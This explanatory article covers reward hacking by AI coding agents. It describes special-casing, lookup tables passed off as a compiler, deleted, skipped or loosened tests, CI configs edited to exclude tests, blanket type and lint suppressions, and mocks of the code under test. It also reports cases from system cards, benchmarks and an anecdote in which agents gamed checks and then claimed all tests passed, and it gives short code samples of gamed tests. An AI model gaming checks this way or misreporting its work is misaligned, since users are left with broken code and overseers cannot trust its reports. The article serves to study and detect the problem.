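# Effects of test-gaming coding models on users and software development

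## How coding models are trained on tests, and what developers use tests for

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly edits files and runs commands until it judges a programming task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. AI companies train the models in these agents largely by rewarding code that passes automated tests. Some of those models learn test gaming, which means making tests or other automatic checks pass without producing the behaviour the checks are meant to verify. This can leave users with unfinished code that looks complete.

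Programmers relied on tests long before language models existed, and the trouble is easiest to follow from that end.

### One small change to a program

An online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A customer spends exactly £50 and finds a delivery charge on the bill. A programmer traces the charge to a line of code that waives it only when the total is greater than 50. The condition should be "greater than or equal to", so the fix is one extra character.

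She writes a test along with the fix: a few lines of code that run the delivery function on a £50 order and compare the result with the correct answer, £0. Programmers call this comparison an assertion. If it holds, the test passes; otherwise the test fails and prints what went wrong. Her test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which is decent evidence that the fix works. It also stays useful, because anyone who later reintroduces the mistake will see the test fail. A project's test suite is all of its tests.

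But the test checks only one order, while the shop's promise covers every order of £50 or more. The suite would still pass if the charge on a £60 order with a £15 refund were wrong. A passing suite is evidence that a program works, but the strength of that evidence depends on which cases someone thought to test.

Other tools examine the code without running it. A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as the text "50" where the function needs the number 50. A linter looks for suspicious or untidy patterns, such as an unused variable. Here, "check" means any automatic judgement of code, whether from a test, a type checker, a linter or a compiler warning.

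The programmer now opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her change into the shared codebase. On the hosting site GitHub, a pull request shows reviewers a description, the results of the automated checks and a line-by-line view of the changed files. Continuous integration (CI), a service that runs the project's checks on every proposed change, produces the results. Green usually means that the tests passed and red that they failed, as the open-source project BeeWare explains to its contributors. In code review, a colleague then reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists an approving review and passing checks as common conditions for merging, and the merge button stays disabled until the change meets the project's conditions. The reviewer relies on the green mark because hardly anyone has time to try every case by hand.

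### How a coding agent works

A coding agent uses the same tools in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to "fix the failing tests". Claude might run the test suite, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. It uses each result to choose the next step. Codex works in much the same way. According to InfoQ (2026), the software adds the output of each tool call to the text that the model reads and calls the model again, until the model signals that it is done and writes a message to the user.

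According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user gets something that Claude "believes works". Test results are often the best outside information Claude has when making that judgement.

Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal, subject to the permissions the user has set. In the shop's codebase, an agent that is allowed to edit the delivery function can usually edit the delivery test as well, and either edit can make a failing test pass.

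### Reinforcement learning on tests

A language model first learns from an enormous quantity of text and code by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When companies train chatbots this way, the score typically comes from a second model that has learned what people prefer. Code can be scored more directly. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes taking the score from a grader or from a set of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. A computer can run the tests millions of times without anyone having to read the code. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, says the approach is attractive because it provides a reliable and scalable learning signal.

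One round of reinforcement learning on tests goes like this:

1. **Task.** The developers take a real change from a public code repository and wind the code back to its state before the change. The Qwen team splits each pull request into a buggy state, a fix and the accompanying tests. Reflection AI, the company behind the coding model Beam, describes a similar procedure in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026): the new tests must fail before the original programmer's change and pass after it, and the change must not break tests that passed before.
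2. **Attempts.** The model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and tries the task several times over, reading files, editing them and running commands.
3. **Test run.** The training system applies the model's edits and runs the tests.
4. **Reward.** In the simplest scheme an attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. **Update.** Training compares the attempts at the same task and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Whatever the model did in the better-than-average attempts becomes more likely, and whatever it did in the worse ones becomes less likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, includes this kind of group comparison among recent methods.

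Developers train coding models this way on a very large scale. Reflection AI filtered several million candidate tasks in programming, mathematics and other fields down to nearly one million. Its model made over 100 million attempts in four weeks. The Qwen team created about 800,000 software tasks by planting bugs in working code.

The plain version of steps 3 and 4 is the same however the model passed the tests. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize pass/fail rewards for giving the same score to attempts with very different debugging quality.

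In a hypothetical example, a model is asked to write a function that gives the delivery date for an order, skipping weekends and public holidays. The tests check six orders, and the model can read them. In ten attempts, the model writes a general solution, but only two pass all six tests because holidays are hard to handle correctly. In ten other attempts, it special-cases the tests with a table that pairs the six orders with their expected dates, and all ten pass. The average reward is 0.2 for the general approach and 1.0 for the special-cased approach.

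The training update compares each attempt's reward with the average across all twenty, which is 12/20, or 0.6. A passing attempt is 0.4 above the average and a failing one is 0.6 below it. These differences add up to 2 × 0.4 − 8 × 0.6 = −4 for the general attempts and 10 × 0.4 = +4 for the special-cased ones. In the next round, the model will therefore use the table more often and try to solve the problem less often, even though the table is useless to any customer whose order is not among the six.

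The result depends on the assumptions. If the model could already write the general solution 9 times out of 10, special-casing would gain it very little. If the model never tried the table, training could not reinforce it. If the grader used held-out tests, which developers keep from the model and run afterwards, the table would fail on six new orders and its reward would be 0. Reflection AI uses hidden tests for some of its tasks for a similar reason.

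Hidden tests also have gaps. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), most training data for software tasks come from automated pipelines whose unit tests nobody has checked for quality. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that larger test suites caught wrong programs the original suites had accepted, and that incorrect fixes passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real software bugs. A model can therefore be rewarded for an incomplete solution even if it never sees the tests.

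Test gaming is the coding form of reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward in a way that the designers did not intend. Reflection AI acknowledges that a model may modify tests, hard-code the expected outputs or exploit weaknesses in the grading software, so a second model inspects the code of each passing attempt at a software task. An attempt that it flags earns no more than a failed attempt of the same length. The engineers had to keep updating the second model's instructions during the training run because Beam kept finding new hacks. The Qwen team also saw new kinds of reward hacking appear late in training. It added a filter for them, inspected the model's attempts by hand and concluded that the filter had effectively eliminated the behaviour. However, a hack that these checks miss still earns the full reward.

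### From the training environment to the user's codebase

Habits from training matter more because real use closely resembles training. The training tasks come from real repositories, so a user's project gives the model a familiar combination of a problem description, a file tree, a terminal and some failing tests. The Qwen team generated some of its earlier training examples with existing agent products, including Claude Code. OpenAI announced in *Introducing Codex* (2025) that it had trained the first Codex model on real-world coding tasks so that the model could run tests repeatedly until they passed. In the same announcement, OpenAI told users that it was still essential to review all the agent's code by hand.

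In training, the tests serve only to determine the reward, and no real customers depend on the example shop's delivery dates. The user of a coding agent wants correct delivery dates, and cares about the tests only as evidence that the dates are correct. A model that has learned to pass tests will serve this user well as long as the easiest way to pass is to do the work.

Some of the protections used in training are also missing when developers use the model. Reflection AI runs the grading tests in a separate environment that the model's other changes cannot reach, then has its second model look for hacks. A user's CI service normally runs the tests as they stand in the pull request. If an agent has weakened the £50 test, CI runs the weakened version, and code that the original test would have caught passes.

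Test gaming can take different forms in different codebases. The agent may special-case the tested inputs, as in the delivery example and as Anthropic reported of one of its own models in 2025. It may delete a test, skip it or loosen its assertion, or suppress a type checker or linter error with a comment. It may replace the component under test with a mock, or stand-in, so that the test no longer exercises the real code. It may add a silent fallback, which replaces a failed operation with a default or invented value and reports no error. Users often also encounter the related problems of false success claims, where the agent says something works but its own evidence doesn't support that, and overreach, where it changes things the user never asked it to touch.

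### How laboratories and evaluators describe the problem now

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a review published in September 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It starts with proxies, which are measures that stand in for what people really want. Passing unit tests, for example, is a proxy for working code. Rogero writes that AI agents often cheat by hard-coding solutions to the tests that check their work or by exploiting the tests themselves.

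METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming benchmark. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same setup.

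These numbers come from benchmarks, so they do not directly measure harm to users. A model that looks up a known fix makes its benchmark score invalid, but the fix may still work, and a programmer might be glad of it. The review's closest evidence from ordinary use is a study of real coding conversations by the research organisation Transluce. It found high rates of overstated success and of weakened monitoring or review, and classed nearly 2% of the conversations as flagrant or highly consequential.

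It is also unclear whether better models game tests more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally reward hacked more, each with one company's models as the exception, and a third that found the opposite. He is more confident that training encourages cheating, because successful cheating raises the score and training reinforces whatever raises the score. He calls this "almost tautologically true". He also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, in which what the user wanted conflicted with what the grader would reward. OpenAI's o3 model favoured what the grader would reward, and did so increasingly as training went on. Rogero says that tests that are harder to exploit reduce the problem, but that nobody has found a remedy that keeps working as models become more capable.

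Not every bad edit by a coding agent comes from training on tests. Rogero points out that reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning, wherever one measure stands in for another. Many bad edits involve no hacking. An agent can misread a vague request, get the holidays wrong or lose track of what the user told it. Anthropic warns that when a long session fills the model's working memory, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary, and detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Some suspicious-looking edits are correct. If the shop raises its free-delivery threshold to £60, the old £50 test is out of date, and a careful programmer would change it too. An agent that rewrites that test may be gaming it, misunderstanding the request or doing its job, and the changed line can look identical in all three cases.

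## Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

An agent can make a failing test pass without editing the test or solving the problem. The usual method is special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answers only for the tested inputs.

### Special-casing in a few lines of code

Suppose the online shop packs four items to a parcel and wants a function that works out how many parcels an order needs. The correct calculation divides the number of items by four and rounds up. The project has three tests:

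```python
assert parcels_needed(4) == 1
assert parcels_needed(5) == 2
assert parcels_needed(12) == 3
```

This version passes all of them:

```python
def parcels_needed(items):
    if items == 4:
        return 1
    if items == 5:
        return 2
    if items == 12:
        return 3
    return 1
```

The function returns 1 for an order of nine items that needs three parcels. Every run of the test suite passes, so the shop won't discover the error until five of the nine items don't fit in the box.

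Hardly any reviewer would approve this function, because its branches match the tests line for line. Other versions are easier to miss. The same answers could sit in a lookup table in a separate file, under a respectable name like `PARCEL_RULES`. (A port of the software library typia contained a lookup table of 168 cases.) Or the model could fit some plausible logic to the examples:

```python
def parcels_needed(items):
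    if items <= 4:
        return 1
    if items <= 8:
        return 2
    return 3
```

This function is correct for orders of one to twelve items and wrong for larger orders. It contains no special cases for the tested inputs. A human programmer in a hurry could have written it in good faith if nobody had told them that customers sometimes order more than twelve items.

A function can also be mostly correct but contain a special case for a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives several examples. In one, Opus 4 had to calculate the sizes of expressions in a database query and could not work out why one test expected a size of 10. Its function calculated the size properly in most cases, but returned 10 whenever a certain argument consisted of two spaces, as it did in that test. The model described this as "clearly a hack" in its commentary but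 submitted the code anyway.

In another example, a test required the program to reject a version number that was valid. Opus 4 wrote code that inspected the call stack, the computer's record of which functions are currently running, to check whether that test was calling it. If so, the code raised the expected error, so the test passed on behaviour that no user would ever get.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

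Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, gives the best account of when special-casing appears. (A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically tried general solutions first, debugging and trying again when tests failed. After repeated failures, it sometimes added special cases for the tests that still failed, particularly when it struggled to find a complete solution, when the tests made conflicting demands, or when unusual inputs didn't fit a general rule. It often, but not always, labelled the result with a comment such as "special case for test XYZ". It also sometimes changed the tests to match its code.

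Anthropic attributed the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Its evidence about the cause is stronger than what an outsider could get from the finished code, because the company had the training transcripts and its automated classifiers had found the pattern in them. User testing had missed it. According to Anthropic, the behaviour was infrequent in normal use and mostly appeared after several attempts at a task. The company added partial fixes and released the model.

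Three months later, the card for the Claude 4 models reported that hard-coding had fallen by an average of 67% in Opus 4 and 69% in Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rates behind those averages varied a lot from one evaluation to another:

| Evaluation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks prone to hacking, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
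| The same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 78% | 47% | 45% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 5% | 10% |

Anthropic hand-picked the tasks in the top two rows because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some tendency to game them, so almost any other model would probably have looked better. The measured drop in hacking was also much larger with the classifier (80% to 91%) than with the hidden tests (43% to 48%). Neither measure is clearly the right one, because hidden tests can fail a genuine solution that has a bug, and a classifier can miss logic that a model has subtly fitted to the examples.

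For the impossible tasks, Anthropic planted a fault, such as a bug in a test or a missing software package, and didn't tell the model. One task asked for a function that calculates the area under a curve. The fourth test expected 0.152621, but the correct answer was about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, failed the faulty test, and then inserted fixed answers for the formulas in all four tests. The inserted branches ignore the range, so the function now returns 0.333 for the area under x² between 0 and 2, instead of the correct 2.667.

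Anthropic repeated the task after adding a few sentences to the request, telling the model not to hard-code any tests and to report any that were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still hard-coded the faulty test. Opus 4 had special-cased that test under the original request, though it mentioned that the expected value looked incorrect. With the longer request, it left its correct function alone and reported the error in the test.

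Evidence on later models is patchier. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems and 20.0% when the model was told not to hack. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These figures may not be comparable with the 2025 table, because Anthropic may have changed the problems in between. If the problems were the same, Opus 4.6 would be far worse than Opus 4 at obeying the instruction, which would be surprising. Rates also depend heavily on the task. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 on a different benchmark was far higher.

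*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reported the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. Anthropic had also added impossible tasks to its alignment testing, which it conceded "still has limits". The audit runs thousands of simulated scenarios, so a good overall score doesn't show how often the model special-cases a test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) claimed further gains in coding. If special-casing still tends to follow repeated failure, stronger models should do it on fewer routine tasks. But people give stronger models harder tasks, so users may not see it any less often. Special-casing has probably become less common since early 2025, but there is no good reason to think it has disappeared.

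### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Special-cased code fails on inputs that the model didn't prepare for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 systems-programming tasks, in which an agent builds software from a written specification. In the benchmark's reference version, the smallest task, a parser for a common data format, takes about 1,500 lines, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000.

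Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each of them exercises one feature. The held-out tests combine the features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might ask for all of that in a single query. The specification already requires such combinations, so the held-out tests add no new demands. The measurement is then a subtraction:

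gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In the most striking case, the task was to build a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex model, ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" calculated a fingerprint of each program it received, used that to find the stored output in the table, and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones, because it could not compile anything.

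Codex had already written a real compiler earlier in the same run. It was 7,900 lines long and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, a gap of 10 points. But Codex was working inside a search program that generated many candidates and favoured whichever scored highest on the visible tests, so the search selected the table over the compiler. Reinforcement learning on tests can favour a lookup table for the same reason, as in the delivery-date example, but no model was being trained here. Any procedure that keeps whatever passes the most visible tests can choose a fake solution. This can also happen when a developer asks for five attempts and merges the one that passes the most tests.

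Zhao and colleagues describe deliberate exploits like this one as rare. Failures to make features work together were far more common. In one database, joining, grouping and filtering each worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. That program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. The researchers say the agent was not deliberately reward hacking. On the compiler task, agents using the same search method as Codex had a median gap of 55 points, so large gaps were normal on that task, although the 97-point compiler was close to the extreme.

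*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad a use of the term. A programmer who built the features one at a time and never got round to connecting them would leave the same gap. The reference programs pass both sets of tests by design, so they don't show how human developers would do under the same conditions. *SpecBench* also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a separate project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of this gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted because the tests used in its development contained only valid ones. This looks like an ordinary omission from a test suite.

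Whatever the cause, the developer sees passing tests that overstate how much of the program works. The gap between the test results and what actually works tends to grow with the size of the project. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with reference versions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the newest ones would probably do better than the early-2026 models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

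Showing the agent more tests helped on some tasks and hurt on others. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that more tests help when the agent can do the work but lacks the information the tests provide, and can widen the gap when the feature combinations are hard to get right.

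*SpecBench* asks agents to build whole systems, often through long automated searches, but most people use agents for smaller changes. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found a more reassuring result in 504 programming steps by four coding agents. The agent's version never passed its tests while failing the project's original tests. This is decent evidence that these agents weren't weakening tests to make them pass, but weaker evidence about special-casing, because special-cased code passes the original tests too.

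### Tests that never run the changed lines

A passing result can also be meaningless because the tests never run the new code. Suppose an agent rewrites the refund code in the shop's program, and all the project's tests cover delivery. The tests will pass even if the new code refunds customers twice. The agent hasn't gamed anything, and may not have noticed the problem.

Programmers look for such holes by measuring coverage, the share of executable lines that the test suite runs at least once. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured coverage of the lines that agents change. They collected 4,882 pull requests, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python, from five agents: Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Of the pull requests that changed program code, 50.4% contained no changes to tests.

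The researchers measured coverage for merged pull requests where they could get the project running and execute its whole test suite, which left 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. They removed any test changes the agent had made, so that they measured only the project's existing tests. Those tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran a single changed line, so passing those tests showed at best that the change hadn't broken something else, not that the new code worked.

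The agents' own tests often added no coverage of the code they had changed. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised average coverage of the changed lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones gained any coverage. Some of the Java changes couldn't gain any because existing tests already ran every changed line. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain had added new tests, but those tests ran code other than the changed lines. A reviewer who sees a new test file next to a new feature is likely to assume that the tests cover the feature.

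Test coverage was especially poor for error-handling code. Of the lines that agents added inside Python's error-handling blocks, 81% never ran during testing. The figure for Java was 86%, but it is based on only 43 lines. This code controls what happens when a payment fails or a file is missing, and a developer is unlikely to trigger it in a few minutes of trying out the program.

Dipongkor and colleagues studied only agents' pull requests, so they can't tell whether human changes to the same projects are better tested. Low coverage by existing tests is partly due to the projects themselves, since some were poorly tested before the agent began work. The Java projects they could run were also smaller than those in the full collection.

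High coverage doesn't show that code is correct either. Coverage measures which lines the tests run, and a test can run a line without checking the result. For example, a test could call `parcels_needed` with 4, 8 and 13 items and assert only that each answer is a number. It would run every line of the version that goes wrong from 13 items upwards, and it would pass. Even a thorough test suite does little to show whether the code suits the project, and maintainers reject some changes that pass every test.

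Current agents still write some tests that check nothing useful. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) removed all the human-written tests from a set of projects and had three agents replace them: Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. All three wrote some vacuous tests, at higher rates in Rust than in Python, and Claude Code and Cursor did worse than Codex. Claude Code also wrote roughly five times as many tests as Codex to reach similar coverage, so the number of passing tests is a poor guide to how much of a program an agent has tested.

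## Tests, type checks and linter rules that agents delete or weaken

An agent that special-cases writes code to fit the tests without changing them. If the agent can edit the tests, it can more easily change a failing test until the broken program passes.

### Changing the test instead of the program

Suppose the example shop charges £4 for delivery on orders under £50, and its program still contains the original mistake:

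```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4
```

The test for a £50 order fails because the function returns 4. An agent with instructions to get the tests passing could add the missing equals sign. It could also edit the test:

```python
# before
assert delivery_charge(50) == 0

# after
assert delivery_charge(50) >= 0
```

The new assertion accepts any charge that isn't negative, so the test passes and the customer still pays £4. Only one character of the test has changed, so a reviewer could easily miss it in a long pull request. Agents can loosen other assertions just as easily, for example by checking only that a list of orders isn't empty, or by allowing a price to be wrong by up to £5.

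A cruder method is to delete the test. Skipping it has nearly the same effect. A marker above the test makes the test runner ignore it, and CI normally still passes because a skipped test doesn't count as a failure. An agent can also leave every test file unchanged and edit the command that CI uses to run them, so that the tests that would fail never start.

An agent can also copy the program's wrong output into the expected value, which gives `assert delivery_charge(50) == 4`. This looks as strict as the original, but it can do more damage than deletion because the test will fail when a programmer later corrects the function, and she may conclude that her fix broke something. An agent can do this without meaning to cheat in projects that use snapshot tests, where a tool records the program's output once and compares later runs with the recording. One command replaces all the recordings,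 so an agent that runs it after a change makes whatever the program now prints the expected output.

Mocks are harder to judge because good tests use them all the time. The shop's tests should use a mock payment service, so that running them doesn't charge anyone's card. The trouble starts when the mock replaces the very thing under test:

```python
delivery_charge = Mock(return_value=0)
assert delivery_charge(50) == 0
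```

This confirms that a mock set to return 0 returns 0. The real function never runs. A less blatant version might call the shop's whole checkout and mock only the delivery calculation inside it.

### The typia port

One developer ran into several of these methods on a single project. Typia is a software library that reads data types written in the programming language TypeScript and generates code to check whether incoming data fits them. It plugs into the TypeScript compiler, which is moving to another language, Go, so typia had to move too. In *AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'*, Nam describes giving the job to coding agents on four nights.

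The agent's task was to translate each file line by line, keep the names and structure, and repeat until the existing tests passed. The tests were about 80,000 lines long and checked 168 sample data types against roughly 21 features.

On the first morning, CI passed, but the agent had reorganised the source code to its own design and lost two thirds of the core logic. It had then deleted every failing test, which shrank the test folder by 70%. In its final report, the agent said that all tests passed, which was true of the remaining tests, but it didn't mention the ones it had deleted.

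For the second attempt, Nam added a rule against modifying, deleting or simplifying tests. The agent left the tests intact, but it ran the original TypeScript version on all 168 sample types, saved the resulting code, and pasted it into lookup tables in the Go version. The run used 8 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), more than all of Nam's other agent runs that year combined. The tests passed until the next day, when he added one new sample type. It served as a held-out test, and every test that touched the table failed.

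Before the third attempt, Nam banned lookup tables of this kind and specified how the program had to build its output. The agent rebuilt typia on top of Zod, a rival library. Some tests still failed, because typia exists largely to handle complicated data types that Zod can't. The agent then edited the CI settings to exclude five groups of tests, including those for the complicated types. Nam's rule covered the contents of the tests but not which tests CI ran.

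Before the fourth attempt, Nam translated one 270-line file by hand and told the agent to translate the next files the same way, one at a time. He also switched to Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The port worked, but Nam says he doesn't know whether the new model or the new instructions made the difference.

This is an anecdote that Nam tells for comic effect about his own experience, and he doesn't name the models behind the failed runs. It can't establish whether training caused the behaviour. But it illustrates well how little banning one shortcut does to prevent the next. Each new rule blocked the method the agent had used the night before, and the agent found another. The hand-translated file gave the agent an example of finished work, which the rules hadn't, and Nam suspects that this narrowed the ways it could interpret the task. That's plausible, though he never tested it separately.

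### When changing a test is a repair

Agents also change tests for good reasons, so an edit alone doesn't prove that an agent gamed the test. A workable rule is to count an edit as a repair if the test passes on correct code and still fails on wrong code, and as a weakening if it lets wrong code through.

Mutation testing measures the second half of this rule. A tool adds one small fault to a working program, runs the tests, removes the fault and adds another. If a test fails, it has caught the fault. The table below compares the original £50 test with the agent's loosened version on ten invented faults in the corrected delivery function.

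| Planted fault | Original test (`== 0`) | Loosened test (`>= 0`) |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | caught | missed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | caught | missed |
| Threshold of 50 becomes 51 | caught | missed |
| Threshold of 50 becomes 500 | caught | missed |
| Threshold of 50 becomes 49 | missed | missed |
| `total` becomes `-total` | caught | missed |
| "Free" delivery costs £1 | caught | missed |
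| The line `return 0` has no effect | caught | missed |
| Ordinary charge of £4 becomes £5 | missed | missed |
| A misspelt name crashes the function | caught | caught |

The original test catches eight of the ten faults, and the loosened one catches only one, a crash. If the agent had deleted the test, skipped it or mocked the function, the score would have been zero. The drop from eight to one shows that the edit weakened the test, even though the original also missed two faults, both of which a second test on a £49 order would catch.

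Suppose the shop raises its threshold to £60 and the agent replaces the outdated test with `assert delivery_charge(60) == 0`. When the same kinds of fault are planted around the new threshold, the new test again catches eight of ten, so the edit is a repair.

Mutation testing can mislead careless users when a test's expected value was copied from the program's output. The assertion `delivery_charge(50) == 4` fails on the correct program before the tool plants any faults, so the rule works there. But a project with a bug may have no correct version to start from. If the tool starts from the buggy function, with its `>`, the copied assertion passes, then fails on many of the tool's changes, including the fix, which changes `>` to `>=`. The tool would count the fix as a fault that the test caught. Mutation testing measures how sensitive a test is to changes in the program. It can't determine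 the correct charge for a £50 order, which has to come from the shop's promise to its customers.

Sometimes the test is wrong. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, a blog post of 28 September, the software-testing trainer Zilberfeld (2026) reports that a coding agent declared a test wrong and rewrote it seven times in a single build. This too is an anecdote. The agent had written both the program and the tests, so a failure could mean a mistake in either or both. One test should have recreated a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first, but it never ran the race. Rewriting it was right, because it could have kept passing without checking anything.

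Zilberfeld only learned about this because he asked Claude to search the build logs for rewritten tests. He admits that he doesn't normally look at the logs if the tests pass. He points out that running a test gives a definite pass or fail, but an agent judges whether a test is wrong through its own reasoning, which the user mostly can't see and which might reach a different conclusion another day. An agent can report that a test was wrong whether it fixed a bad test or weakened a good one.

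Whether an agent should change a test depends a good deal on who wrote it. An agent can correct a test it wrote ten minutes earlier, because that test is still a draft. But a test that a person wrote three years ago may be the only record of what the program has to do. Anthropic's area-under-a-curve task, which has one faulty expected value, imitates this second situation. Correcting the value would count as a repair by the rule above, but it is better to report the error and leave the test alone, as Claude Opus 4 did when told to. The user can then decide whether the value is a mistake or a requirement that the agent doesn't know about.

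### Type checkers, linters and compiler warnings

An agent can silence other checks in much the same way. In this line of TypeScript, the shop adds £4 for delivery to the total from a web form:

```typescript
const toPay: number = form.total + 4;
```

Web forms supply text, so `form.total` holds the text "30" and not the number 30. The type checker reports an error, because the result would be text where the program needs a number. The fix is to convert the text to a number first. A quicker way to get rid of the error is a type escape:

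```typescript
const toPay: number = (form.total as any) + 4;
```

Marking a value as `any` switches off type checking for it. The type error disappears, but the program joins "30" and "4" end to end and bills the customer £304. Anything the program calculates from an `any` value usually becomes `any` as well, so one such edit can hide mistakes in code the agent never touched.

An ignore comment can hide more errors than the one it was added to silence. In Python, `# type: ignore` at the end of a line silences every type error on that line. If a colleague later introduces a different error there, the type checker won't report it.

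An agent that gets one warning about an unused variable can turn off the rule in the project's settings file, far from the line that caused the warning. The linter will then stop reporting unused variables anywhere in the project, including in code written later. Unused variables are often harmless, but one can also be a sign of a bug, such as a refund that somebody calculated and forgot to subtract.

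Compilers for languages such as C will similarly build a program despite a warning, and a single option can turn off all warnings. This hides problems such as variables that the program reads before giving them a value, which can make results change from one run to the next.

Every major tool of this kind offers a way to suppress warnings, because the tools are often wrong. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handles warnings from SonarQube, which checks Java code for likely faults. The agent decides whether each warning is genuine, then repairs the code if it is and suppresses the warning if it is not. It can suppress a warning with the comment `//NOSONAR`, which silences every warning on one line, or with the annotation `@SuppressWarnings`, which silences one chosen rule throughout a method or class. The researchers told the agent to prefer the comment, because an annotation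 on a whole class can accidentally hide other warnings, including those about code added later.

The repair rule also applies to these cases. Unlike a blanket suppression, a reasonable one still lets the check report a real fault nearby.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) counts how often agents suppress more than they need to. The researchers had agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 add type checking to two old commercial programs totaling about 81,000 lines of JavaScript. Type checking initially produced 633 errors. The agents dealt with all of them in about 20 minutes, for about $25, without changing how the programs behaved.

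On average over three runs, they did so with 409 suppressions. The researchers judged 383 of these necessary and 26 unnecessary, an excess of 6.8%. All 26 were in the larger program. The agent sometimes suppressed an error at each place where it surfaced instead of once at its source. The number of necessary suppressions was probably high because the agent wasn't allowed to change the programs' behaviour, and it can't fix a real bug without doing so.

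This result is fairly reassuring about needless suppression, at least for a supervised job with a clear goal. It has little bearing on an agent that runs into a type error at the end of a long task and is only trying to clear it. The result also shows how little a clean type check can mean, since a developer who saw only the final output would see no errors despite the 409 suppressions.

### Mocks and deletions across many projects

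Anecdotes about weakened tests are easy to find, partly because people rarely write about agents that leave tests alone. Two studies of public code on GitHub give a broader picture.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects whose files showed signs of agent use. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. Agents also touched tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of other commits.

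The 10-point gap shrinks within individual projects. In the 282 projects with between 10 and 49 agent commits, the median share was 27% for agents and 24% for others, an effect size Hora and Robbes call negligible. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, it was 36% against 28%, a small effect. Some of the overall gap therefore seems to come from which projects use agents. Commit size may explain some of the rest, since a commit with ten new tests has more chances to include a mock than a commit with one. The study doesn't adjust for this.

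The method also can't identify needless mocks. Hora and Robbes looked for new names containing words such as "mock", "fake" or "stub", so a sensible stand-in for a payment service counts the same as a mock of the function under test. They found that agents mock more often, but this doesn't establish whether agents mock too much, as the paper's title asks.

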